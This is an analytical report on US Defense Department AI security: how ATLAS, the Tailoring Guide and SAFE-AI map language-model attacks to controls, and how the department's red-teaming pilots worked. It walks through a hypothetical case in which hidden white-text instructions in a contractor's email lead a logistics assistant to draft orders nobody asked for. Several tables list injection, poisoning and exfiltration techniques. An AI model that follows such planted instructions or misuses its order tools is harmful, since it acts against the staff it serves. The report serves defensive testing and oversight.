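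Now suppose the email contains no instruction, only the contractor's false claim that another depot has run out of pumps and urgently needs the spares. The assistant reports the claim accurately, and the officer asks for a transfer order. Neither "prompt injection" nor "goal hijack" fits, because the model did what its user asked. ATLAS comes closest with AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which includes false information in a source that an agent's tool reads and has the lowest maturity grade. OWASP's LLM08 is written for systems with a retrieval store, and this was an email. NIST's indirect injection requires the attacker to give the model directions. Such lies are much older than language models, but the assistant's tidy summary may make this one more convincing than the contractor's email. A tester who tries this attack may have to write up the result without a label that fits.

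## How defense guidance turns catalog entries into security controls

A Defense Department program office, the staff that buys and manages a system, works from a list of security controls, which are safeguards that an assessor can check. NIST publishes the main catalog of controls as Special Publication 800-53 and gives each one a code. For example, AC-6 is Least Privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access it needs. An ATLAS entry does not oblige anyone in the department to act, but the attack technique it describes becomes work for the program office once somebody connects it to a control.

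### What a program office must do

The binding rules in this process apply to AI and non-AI systems alike. DoD (2025) describes them in the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, the Chief Information Officer's advice on securing AI systems. Federal law makes agencies responsible for protecting the systems that they or their contractors operate. Within the department, Instruction 8510.01 sets out the Risk Management Framework, which every system must follow.

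For the sustainment assistant, the office would first rate how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the mission. It would then select the matching set of controls from Committee on National Security Systems Instruction 1253, which an October 2023 memorandum made mandatory for all the department's systems. The office would tailor that set to the system and record every deviation in a security plan. An assessor would check the result, and a named official would decide whether to authorize the system.

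The depot's office has much more freedom in choosing extra controls for AI. DoD calls the Guide "tailoring guidance and best practices" and leaves stakeholders to decide which of its controls are appropriate and feasible. The office could decline a control from the Guide, but it could not deploy the assistant without an authorization. Later law or policy can make the Guide's advice mandatory, so the office also has to check the current defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year, and the department's latest memoranda on AI.

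### What the Tailoring Guide names and omits

The Guide first appeared on July 2, 2024, and version 2 is dated July 14, 2025. It covers any AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates on its behalf. It does not apply retroactively, but owners of existing systems should use it for upgrades and annual reviews. It sets no expectations for how well a system performs its task.

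DoD writes that the Guide "heavily relies on ATLAS", along with interviews of department specialists and the CIO's own analysis. The resulting Appendix B has a pair of tables for each of four phases: design, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. The first table lists threats beside broad mitigations. The second lists controls and shows whether each applies to the AI model or to the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and networks that host it. The controls for models are the main addition in version 2.

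The four threat tables have 31 entries in total, and most describe attacks on a classifier or its training data. They include compromising suppliers, poisoning training sets, copying a model by querying it, and flooding a model with meaningless data. Several entries for deployment and use repeat older ATLAS names, such as Discover Model Ontology, which means finding out what kinds of output a model can give.

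No entry names prompt injection, jailbreaks, retrieval poisoning or the misuse of an agent's tools. The closest is "Injection Attacks", which has no explanation. It could include prompt injection, but many security staff would take it to mean SQL injection. In the development table, "data injection" means adding records to a training set.

The Guide's age explains only some of these gaps. ATLAS added most of its entries on agents after version 2, and RAG Poisoning only four months before it. But prompt injection, jailbreaks and plugin abuse had been in ATLAS since October 2023, more than eight months before version 1. DoD calls the appendix a starting point and sends readers to the ATLAS website for detail, so an office that used only the tables would miss attacks listed on the site.

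The tables also link threats to controls only by phase. In the deployment and use phase, 23 threats share one paragraph of mitigation and a list of about 120 controls and control enhancements (additions that strengthen a control). An assessor can't tell which of these DoD intended for injection attacks.

A second difficulty comes from how the department assesses the parts of an AI system. The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. The model instead goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, and the resulting evidence, such as scan and test results, becomes part of the infrastructure's authorization package. Adding a model to an authorized system typically doesn't require a new authorization, but the authorizing official makes the final decision.

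The contractor's attack needs both the model and the order tool. Testing the model alone leaves out the order tool, and a server scan looks for known software flaws, so the office could do both without ever trying the attack. If the office replaces the model a year later, the old red-team results may also no longer hold. DoD recommends testing AI in realistic, contested conditions to confirm that supply-chain threats are under control, and the same advice would suit prompt injection. However, penetration testing (CA-8) appears only in the development table.

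### SAFE-AI's finer mapping

MITRE published a more detailed mapping in April 2025. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, wrote for federal agencies in general because NIST had not yet revised its control catalog for AI. Their report is MITRE's own work and has no official force. It divides an AI-enabled system into four elements:

- The environment is the infrastructure, including the network, computing power and storage.
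- The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs.
- AI data is the material used to train and tune models.

Each threat entry includes a description of the concern, controls for the affected elements, a related ATLAS technique and an estimate of the risk that would remain. Coverage of language models is much better than in the Guide, but still incomplete.

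| Attack | Tailoring Guide, Appendix B | SAFE-AI's threat table |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Only "Injection Attacks" | Own entry |
| Indirect prompt injection | Only "Injection Attacks" | Own entry |
| Jailbreak | Not named | Described under direct prompt injection |
| Retrieval poisoning | Not named | No entry; data poisoning is closest |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Not named | Excessive Agency; Insecure Plugin Design |
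| Poisoned agent memory | Not named | No entry |

A retrieval store doesn't clearly fit any of the four elements. The depot's manuals and old reports are neither training nor tuning data, yet they shape the model's answers as much as training does. An office using SAFE-AI could still treat the store as AI data, so that someone is responsible for who can write to it.

### From indirect prompt injection to six controls

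SAFE-AI ties indirect prompt injection to six controls, all for the AI platform. It also includes interview questions for assessors to ask a system's owner. The table paraphrases one question for each control and shows where the same control appears in the Guide.

| Control | A question in SAFE-AI | Phases in the Guide |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 Least Privilege | What keeps the chat plugin away from sensitive information? | Development; deployment and use |
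| AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | What audit records exist for the plugin? | Development |
| CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change | How does the organization authorize changes to the plugin? | Development; deployment and use |
| SI-3 Malicious Code Protection | What scans for indirect prompt injections? | Deployment and use |
| SI-4 System Monitoring | How does the system detect them? | Development; deployment and use |
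| SI-10 Information Input Validation | What validation prevents them? | Deployment and use |

All six controls appear somewhere in the Guide, but a reader would need SAFE-AI to connect them to this attack. The Guide's deployment table omits log review (AU-6), which is odd because once the assistant is in use, the log of its tool calls may be the only evidence that it drafted an order the supply officer never requested.

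The omission probably does little harm, because the six controls are not new. Kressel and colleagues list all of them in NIST's standard set for moderate-impact systems, so an ordinary logistics system at that level would normally have them already. The mapping mainly changes what an assessor looks for. For example, offices usually satisfy SI-3 with antivirus software, which would not catch the contractor's white text. An assessor who used SAFE-AI's question would find that the depot had the control but no protection against this attack.

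The interview format has a weakness because the expected answers are sentences with blanks, such as a statement that the platform contains certain "input validation checks" to prevent indirect prompt injection, and an owner can fill the blank with the name of a product. The assessor then knows that the depot has a filter but not whether it works. The red team can test that. Each answer gives the testers a specific target, so the team should ask for the completed interviews before planning its trials.

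### Whether input validation means anything in plain English

Input validation has a clear meaning for most software. A national stock number, which identifies an item in the US military supply system, has 13 digits, so a form can reject anything else. The office can write down this rule, and an assessor can test it by typing in letters.

Nobody can write such a rule for the content of an email. The office can check some features other than the wording, such as file type, length, invisible characters and white text on a white background. The last check would catch the contractor's hidden line, but he could write the same sentence in black in the middle of a paragraph about delivery dates.

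A rule against instructions wouldn't work either, because legitimate business email is full of them. "Please send the spare pumps by Friday" is an instruction, and the officer needs to see it in her summary. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and what the writer has the right to ask for, not on its format.

Software sold as a prompt filter therefore typically estimates how closely a text resembles an attack, so it will miss some attacks and block some honest messages. The useful evidence about a filter is how often it fails against people trying to get past it, which a statement that SI-10 is in place doesn't include. Kressel and colleagues accept that the controls have limits, because malicious prompts can come from any source the owner doesn't control, and a prompt that exploits a model's flaws may not look malicious.

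The Guide adds an enhancement called Predictable Behavior, SI-10(3), and applies it to AI models. The office could document exactly how the stock-number form handles a bad number, but nobody can list in advance all the bad inputs to a model that reads English, and the model may answer the same text differently on different runs. The office could promise predictable behavior only for the software around the model. For instance, that software could block the message tool in any turn in which the assistant has read outside email, and a tester could check that it does.

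Validation is also clearer when the model calls a tool. A call to draft a transfer order has a part number, a quantity and a destination, and ordinary software can reject an excessive quantity or an unapproved depot. SAFE-AI includes a question about how the owner validates plugin inputs, and it recommends strict, parameterized inputs, meaning fixed fields instead of free text. Such checks would stop a crude attack, but they would miss the contractor's order if it named a real pump, a real depot and a plausible quantity, because its only fault is that nobody at the depot asked for it.

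Controls that limit the consequences don't depend on reading the email correctly. One is the signature on each transfer order. For excessive agency, Kressel and colleagues advise developers to require human approval for all actions, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully the officer checks each order. Information Flow Enforcement (AC-4) also looks relevant, since the attack depends on outside text flowing into an official order. SAFE-AI maps this control to leaks of sensitive information but not to indirect prompt injection, which seems to be an oversight.

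SAFE-AI's questions for SI-20 (Tainting) are about marking models so that their owner can tell whether somebody has stolen them. Despite its name, SI-20 is the wrong control for marking untrusted text and following it through the system, which the depot needs to do to defend against hidden instructions.

The security plan is more useful to testers if it states the rule that each control enforces on the system. For example, a red team can try to disprove "The order tool refuses any destination that is not on the approved list" but has nothing to disprove in "SI-10 implemented."

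### The CDAO's memo and toolkit

The Guide leaves performance to the CDAO, whose Responsible AI Toolkit covers more than security. The CDAO also published interim guidance on generative AI in October 2023 and a memorandum, *Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative AI*, in July 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the memorandum gave the department's components guidance on dealing with the risks of generative AI before they cause trouble. The GenAI toolkit, launched in December 2024, puts the memorandum into practice through assessments and tools for project leaders.

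A pilot team should therefore examine risk from design through use, not only before launch. The depot's assistant is the kind of project the CDAO plans to pilot. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* offers the toolkit alongside plans for pilots in fields that Task Force Lima identified before it closed in December 2024, including logistics, intelligence and operational planning.

The people running the project use the toolkit themselves, so its assessments are largely self-assessments. The CDAO presents the memorandum as guidance, and neither it nor the toolkit replaces the authorization that Instruction 8510.01 requires. An authorizing official can use a completed assessment to judge how carefully the team prepared, but will also want results from people who did not build the assistant and have no stake in whether it passes.

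When separate staff handle security and performance, an attack can occur that neither group takes responsibility for. According to DoD, authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance measures should inform their decisions. Suppose the contractor's email makes the assistant leave a late delivery out of its summary. The security staff may see no breach, since no data left the depot and nobody broke into an account. The performance staff may record it as one poor summary among a thousand good ones.

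### Assurance cases

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) from the CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory propose a way to combine such results. They warn that separate reviews can each approve a system that has a serious weakness. For example, penetration testers might look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither group would consider whether a manipulated input could make the robot move dangerously.

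Their remedy is an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Its main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope and without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The developers break this claim into smaller ones and gather evidence for each, including existing test reports and security results. Stakeholders review the argument and accept it or send it back. The case is reassessed at regular intervals and after major changes, so replacing the assistant's model would require a new assessment.

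The framework is a research proposal, not department policy. Kapusta and colleagues call for rigorous red-teaming against inputs designed to deceive a system, but they leave the choice of methods and acceptable risk levels to developers and their organizations. They mention generative AI only in passing and acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programs can apply it.

It can still help a red team decide what its results are evidence for. The depot's office might claim that no outside email can cause the assistant to draft an order that the officer did not request. One successful attack would disprove this claim, but failed attacks would only make it more credible. The office might then make a weaker claim, such as that these drafts are rare and the officer catches them before signing. Testing that claim would require real supply officers as well as the software.

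The main claim applies only "within its defined scope." If the office defined that scope as processing trustworthy documents, a hostile email would fall outside it and the claim would still hold after a successful attack. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to include foreseeable misuse when they document the scope. Hostile email belongs in the scope because the assistant reads messages from contractors every working day.

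## Task Force Lima and the Pentagon's first language-model red-teaming

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima on August 10, 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. In a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she asked the task force to evaluate generative AI across the department, recommend uses for it and identify ways to limit its risks. The task force could only advise. It sent its lessons to a council on responsible AI, and other offices decided whether to turn them into policy.

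The CDAO chaired the task force, and Hicks named five other offices as partners, including the CIO and the office that oversees intelligence and security. Her list, which was not exhaustive, did not include the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office arranges red teams for some tests.

Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo was the mission commander. According to CDAO (2023), his team included people from the military services, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies, with experts from industry and universities. In late 2023, Lugo told DefenseScoop for *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* that the core team had roughly 15 people. Close to 500 others around the department helped as a secondary duty.

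Lugo planned the work in three phases. In the "learn" phase, the task force asked the department how people were using generative AI or wanted to use it, and received about 180 use cases. In the "accelerate" phase, it would join projects already under way and gather material for new test methods, risk assessments and mitigations. In the "guide" phase, it would give its conclusions to the CDAO Council, a body of senior officials, for policy decisions.

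Lugo also wanted a standard of acceptable performance for each group of uses, and he compared this to self-driving cars, which may be ready for some roads but not others. A model that summarizes a newsletter well enough might not be good enough for a contractor's delivery notices. The comparison works for ordinary errors but not for attacks, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until the model follows the instructions in it, while a road does not adapt to a car's weaknesses.

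The task force also drafted interim guidance on language models. The guidance's classification level kept it from circulating widely, so outsiders cannot check whether it covered prompt injection.

### What officials said in 2024

Lugo spoke at the CDAO's symposium in February 2024. Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) includes his estimate that people wanted only a chatbot in about 60 percent of the use cases. He gave the example of an email summary that leaves out the one message telling you to attend a meeting with your boss. He believed people would learn the technology's limits only by using it. In Nextgov's account, he does not mention red teams or attackers.

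A line hidden in a contractor's email could cause the same omission, so a tester who finds a message missing should check the emails the model read.

In July, Radha Plumb, by then head of the CDAO, said the task force's recommendations would help officials develop the infrastructure for generative AI, according to Washington Technology's *DOD's generative AI task force will help set guardrails for broader use* (2024). DiNardo (2024) reported in *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* that the final report was due in August, but it did not appear then. From August to late October, Pentagon spokespeople did not grant an interview with Lugo or his colleagues, according to DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024). One spokesperson said the CDAO was reviewing the findings in light of a new national security memorandum on AI.

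### The executive summary of December 2024

The department closed the task force on December 11, 2024, and published a three-page account, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. The CDAO found many promising uses but warned that technical problems restrict where the department can deploy the models. It listed hallucinations (fluent but false statements), the difficulty of explaining a model's answers, "security vulnerabilities, and limited test and evaluation techniques." The last two are connected, because an office with poor test methods will not know how many vulnerabilities its system has. The CDAO added that the security concerns change faster than the department's older procedures for authorizing networks.

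Its first recommendation was to keep running pilots, with test and evaluation teams embedded in them. Testers who join a pilot early can see the system prompt and the logs of tool calls, and can repeat an attack when the developers change the model. But testers who work beside developers for months may become reluctant to fail the product. A test team is also not necessarily a red team, and could finish a pilot without trying any attacks, such as sending the system a hostile email.

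The CDAO's summary contains no red-team results and no mention of ATLAS or any other attack catalog. Other releases fill only part of this gap. The CIO's Tailoring Guide draws heavily on ATLAS, but it contains advice about controls rather than test results. The CDAO published one figure from a red-teaming exercise, the number of findings from a medical pilot, but did not describe the findings.

### The bias bounties

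That pilot belonged to the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program, which the CDAO ran separately from the task force. The program's work with the public began with a bounty for finding bias in language models, which the CDAO announced on January 29, 2024. It resembled the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. The CDAO worked with ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI, and started with open-source chatbots, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Craig Martell, then the head of the CDAO, thought the results could strongly affect the department's AI policies.

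The bounty offered $24,000 in prizes, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). ConductorAI and Bugcrowd would score the submissions with a rubric and divide the money. Their brief used a legal definition of bias, in which an algorithm's output disproportionately affects a group protected by federal law. In securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a security blogger who took part described the exercise as a pioneering effort.

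The legal definition makes a finding hard to prove. If a participant asks a chatbot to assess two job applicants who differ only in sex, and the man gets a warmer assessment, the gap may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The participant would have to repeat the comparison many times, and try other jobs and wordings, before claiming a disproportionate impact, whereas one transcript is often enough to prove an ordinary security flaw.

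The attack catalogs also mostly don't cover bias. A model can treat two patients differently without being attacked, so ATLAS has no obvious entry for such behavior. The bounty broadened what the department called red-teaming, but the department learned little from it about what an enemy could do.

In a later release, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the department mentioned a "valuable" red-teaming exercise with a financial bounty in the spring of 2024. This could be the January bounty, which may have continued into spring, or a second one. The release gives no results for the exercise.

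### The medical pilot

The program's best-known exercise took place in the fall of 2024, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit that evaluates algorithms, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health-record systems. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models in two roles, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The department announced the results on January 2, 2025.

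DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare'* (2025) has the fullest account of the design, mostly from a department spokesperson:

1. Reviewers inside and outside the project examined the plans.
2. The organizers invited clinicians and analysts from the military health system who had expressed interest, and kept the volunteers anonymous.
3. Participants received instructions to imitate real situations, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional cases.
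4. The organizers masked the identities of the three models.

Fictional cases protected patients and let a clinician write a note with a known trap in it, such as an allergy mentioned once in passing. But invented notes usually have fewer abbreviations, copied paragraphs and contradictions than real ones, so the test may have been easier for the models than real notes on a ward would be.

The spokesperson also said the exercise was designed to minimize selection bias, but did not explain how. People who volunteer to test AI probably differ from the average doctor. They may be more curious about it or more suspicious of it.

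When DefenseScoop asked which models took part, the spokesperson said that masking prevented bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, who might be harsher on a brand they disliked, but it doesn't explain why the names stayed secret after the evaluation ended.

The spokesperson confirmed that some findings concerned demographic bias but gave no examples. The release and DefenseScoop's account don't include scoring rules, so it is unclear what participants had to show for a bad answer to count as a finding. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and was writing a playbook for other parts of the department to run their own exercises. Neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to have been published, and there appears to be no fuller public report on the pilot.

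### What 800 findings can show

The count works out to about four findings per participant, or roughly 130 for each combination of model and role. It does not measure how unsafe the models were, and some of the coverage went further than the department did. MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* refers to "vulnerabilities" where the department's release described "potential" vulnerabilities and biases.

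The number of attempts matters most for estimating how often the models fail. If 200 participants had each tried ten prompts, 800 findings would mean that 40 percent of attempts turned up a problem, but if each had tried a hundred, the rate would be 4 percent. Even an accurate rate would come from people who were looking for problems, so it would not measure how often the models fail for doctors on an ordinary shift.

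How the organizers count duplicates could change the total just as much. Suppose one model tends to drop whatever comes last in a long note, and fifty clinicians notice that it has left out an allergy, a dose or a follow-up appointment. The organizers could count fifty findings, three kinds of omission or one underlying fault. A good report would give both the number of findings and the number of distinct faults, because a fault that fifty people find independently is more likely to turn up in practice than one found by a single person.

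The count of findings also doesn't show how severe they were. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy, which could kill someone, counts the same as one that calls a patient "Mrs." instead of "Ms." Eight hundred findings might include two hundred potentially fatal errors or none. A severity scale would need to exist before the test and account for whether the doctor would probably have caught the mistake.

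Without these figures, nobody outside the project can tell which of the three models did best, whether note summaries were riskier than advice, or whether a later version has improved. If a second exercise produced 400 findings, the models might have become safer, or half as many people might have taken part.

The count still has some value. A single confirmed case is enough to disprove a claim that a model never leaves out an allergy, and it would be surprising if none of the 800 held up. The pilot also showed that the department could recruit a large group of clinicians and collect usable reports from them. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) quotes Matthew Johnson, the CDAO's lead on the project, calling the pilot an "essential pathfinder" for producing test data, a reasonable description that is more modest than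 the headlines.

The benchmark datasets could have been the most lasting result. To make one, an evaluator would take a finding, save the fictional note and the question, and write down what an acceptable answer must contain. Evaluators would then run a new vendor's model on the same case many times. The saved cases only show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, so new people will have to find its new ones. If the cases become public, a vendor can also train its model on them.

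### Crowds of clinicians and small security teams

Johnson (2025), who was the department's chief of responsible AI, gave part of the reasoning for crowdsourcing in a set of slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*. He listed three difficulties in testing AI: the technology moves fast, the department lacks trained staff, and methods for testing whether models behave as intended are new. His answers were to crowdsource, automate and draw on several disciplines. Crowdsourcing helps with the staff shortage because a clinician doesn't need security training to notice dangerous advice.

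The strength of a red-teaming crowd depends on who is in it. The public challenge at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention drew people who like breaking software. Its organizers wanted to get beyond one-off jailbreaks, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The medical pilot's volunteers knew how a discharge note should read and probably had little interest in jailbreaks.

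The table shows who would be more likely to find particular faults in an assistant that summarizes clinical notes. The faults are invented and are not findings from the pilot.

| Fault | Who is more likely to find it | Closest catalog entry |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a drug allergy | Clinicians | OWASP LLM09 Misinformation, loosely |
| The advice changes when only the patient's sex changes | Clinicians, with analysts to compare many answers | No close match in ATLAS |
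| A hidden line in a referral letter alters the summary | Security team | AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection |
| A false guideline in the retrieval store changes a recommended dose | Security team to plant it, clinicians to judge the harm | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning |
| A false preference in the assistant's memory affects later patients | Security team | AML.T0080.000 Context poisoning through memory |
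| The assistant emails a patient's record to an outsider | Security team | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Clinicians would rarely test the last four. They act as users, while most of these attacks come from other people who write to a shared folder or send a letter. A participant in the medical pilot could have hidden an instruction in one of the fictional notes, but participants had instructions to imitate normal work, and few doctors would think to try it. Other entries require access that a chat window doesn't provide. A user cannot see whether someone altered the model before the hospital received it (AML.T0010), or whether the display software would send data out through an image link (AML.T0077).

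The design of the test also limits what a crowd can find. Public accounts of the medical pilot mention three models and two roles, but no retrieval store, memory or tools. If the pilot had no tools, even an expert security team could not have tested tool misuse there.

Security specialists can miss the operational consequences of the failures they find. They might get the sustainment assistant to swap one hydraulic pump for another in a draft order and rate the result as trivial, not knowing that the second pump doesn't fit the aircraft. A mechanic would see that the error could ground a squadron. Supply staff would be the first to notice that the assistant had read "10" as ten pumps when the form meant ten boxes.

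For the depot, it would make sense to use both, with the supply staff going first. In a few days of ordinary work, twenty officers and mechanics could list the errors that would hurt the mission most. A security team of three or four could try to cause those errors through email, shared folders and the order tool. The officers could then process a batch of orders containing some of the successful fakes, without knowing which, to see how many fakes they sign. The sequence could change if time is short. If outside email can already reach the order tool, the specialists should start there, because a few people can test that path in an afternoon and a crowd would probably miss it.

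The medical volunteers were not the kind of cyber red team governed by Instruction 8585.01, and did not need to be because they worked with fictional cases.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell and the recommendations by 2026

On the day Task Force Lima closed, the department announced its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO would manage with the Defense Innovation Unit. Plumb said the Cell would serve fields ranging from financial management and logistics to operations planning and autonomous systems (Washington Times, 2024). The emphasis had changed from studying generative AI to putting it into use. Three weeks later, in its release on the medical pilot, the department described continued crowdsourced testing as critical to the Cell's progress.

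The task force had not left all its work to the Cell. In the executive summary, the CDAO assigned each remaining job to a lead office and supporting offices. It took the lead on all of them itself, with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation supporting the search for better test methods. By mid-2026, the public record on the recommendations most relevant to red teams looked like this:

| Recommendation | Public evidence |
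|---|---|
| Give staff secure alternatives to commercial chatbots | GenAI.mil provides commercial models to the whole department at IL5 and above |
| Keep writing guidance for projects | GenAI Toolkit, December 2024 |
| Improve test methods | Guidebook for government test teams, February 2025 |
| Embed test teams in pilots | No clear public evidence |
| Speed up authorizations | No clear public evidence of how language models have fared |

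The most visible change is in access. In 2024 the task force recommended that the department expand two of its own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. By June 2026 the CDAO listed GenAI.mil, whose models include Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as one of its leading projects.

The toolkit came out on the same day as the executive summary. The CDAO added 33 tools for the risks of generative AI and a screening guide that helps a project's leaders decide whether they need generative AI. The guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), helps government teams plan developmental testing of AI systems in general, while they are still being built. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program makes free software for testing AI, but CDAO (2024) described the program before the task force closed, so it can't count as a result of the recommendations.

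Progress on red-teaming itself is harder to find. In his slides, Johnson lists frontier AI red-teaming among his office's lines of work but names no system or result. The CDAO's *AI Assurance* page would be a natural place to publish the crowdsourcing playbook, but in May 2026 it read only "Coming Soon." The department may well have continued testing without publishing the results. It has good reasons to keep the details of a working attack secret, but those reasons don't apply to a playbook for organizing volunteers.

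*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, recommends red-teaming before deployment, common safety thresholds in procurement and a shared store of benchmarks. These would replace evaluations that vendors lead or that offices arrange case by case. A shared store would suit the medical pilot's datasets, because a hospital choosing a new model could rerun the cases that earlier models had failed.

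The CDAO's 2026 project list also includes Enterprise Agents, whose staff are writing a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely. The department's published red-teaming gives them almost no evidence about what happens when an attacker reaches an agent that can act, because the bias bounty concerned chatbots' answers and, as far as public accounts show, the medical pilot did not involve tools.

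## What generative AI does in defense planning, intelligence and logistics

The sustainment assistant reads contractors' email and drafts transfer orders, and those two facts determine most of its test plan. If no outside text reached it, only an insider could plant an instruction. A planted instruction could produce a misleading answer but not an order if the assistant had no tools. The department's real systems vary in what they read and what they can change. Officials usually describe them by number of users and hours saved, so outsiders have to work out these details from press releases, user reviews and vendors' documents.

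### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the department's unclassified network, in June 2024. It had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. NIPRGPT paired a language model with retrieval-augmented generation. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) said the chatbot had an authorization to operate.

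The Army blocked it anyway in April 2025, citing "cybersecurity and data governance," according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The two decisions are compatible because an authorization records that one official accepted the risk, and another service may judge the same risk differently.

The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on December 31, 2025, to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. DefenseScoop reported that uploaded files did not transfer automatically, so users had to export critical files and save them in an official repository. A poisoned file in a NIPRGPT workspace would therefore not have reached GenAI.mil on its own, but a user who exported it to an official repository would have moved it to a more trusted location.

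The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* reports that CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, has 75,000 users and was first deployed in the spring of 2024. It handles unclassified data on one network and classified data on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network. At the time of the article, the Army wanted to add internet access but hadn't yet, so an attacker couldn't reach the model through a web page. He might still reach it through a document, because reports on a Secret network may quote foreign newspapers or captured papers that contain a sentence he planted.

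DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that CamoGPT had become a research and development tool again after the Army released its Enterprise LLM Workspace for general use. The Workspace runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that offers several models. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* describes it as accredited for controlled unclassified information, with a move to SIPRNet planned. The Workspace generated that article from prompts, so a tester should confirm the features it lists with the Army. Neither the Air Force nor the Army appears to have published red-team results for these systems.

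### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Service members, civilian staff and contractors with a common access card, the department's smart identity card, can use it, Federal Times reported. The War Department (2025) said in its launch release that it had certified all the platform's tools for controlled unclassified information at IL5. Individual services add their own limits. The Navy told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by April 30, 2026, but forbids users to enter health records or information that identifies a person, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). A tester could check whether the software enforces that rule or leaves it to users.

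The access card controls who can type into the chat window, but not what else reaches the model. Gemini's answers are "grounded" in Google Search, meaning that software runs a search and adds the results to the model's input. The department presents this as a protection against hallucinations, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page some chance of getting text into a model that works with the department's sensitive data.

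Some service members worried that bad search results would corrupt this feature's answers. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes the results as cached, or saved earlier. If so, a tester who opens the live page may not see the text the model received, and would need the saved copy to explain an odd answer.

Users also supply text. A Marine Corps directive described by MeriTalk lists file uploads and retrieval from the user's own documents. A personal collection mostly affects the person who made it, but a shared one, such as the department policy documents searched by the CDAO's GAMECHANGER tool, can affect everyone who uses it. In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER into GenAI.mil. An outsider would probably find official policy documents hard to alter, but one altered document could mislead everyone who asked about that policy.

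On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude before a dispute over Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. ChatGPT Mil offers files, projects and custom GPTs, chatbots that users set up with particular instructions. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists workspaces and reusable "playbooks" for Grok. *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary from Savage Minds, mentions an "Offline Search" in ChatGPT Mil but doesn't explain what it searches.

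A red team therefore has three models to test, each inside a different product. An injection that fails against Gemini might work on Grok, so a finding against "GenAI.mil" is of little use unless the report names the model and the feature.

### How many people use it, and who tested it

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The count passed 1.2 million by April 23, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and the count reached 1.7 million by early July.

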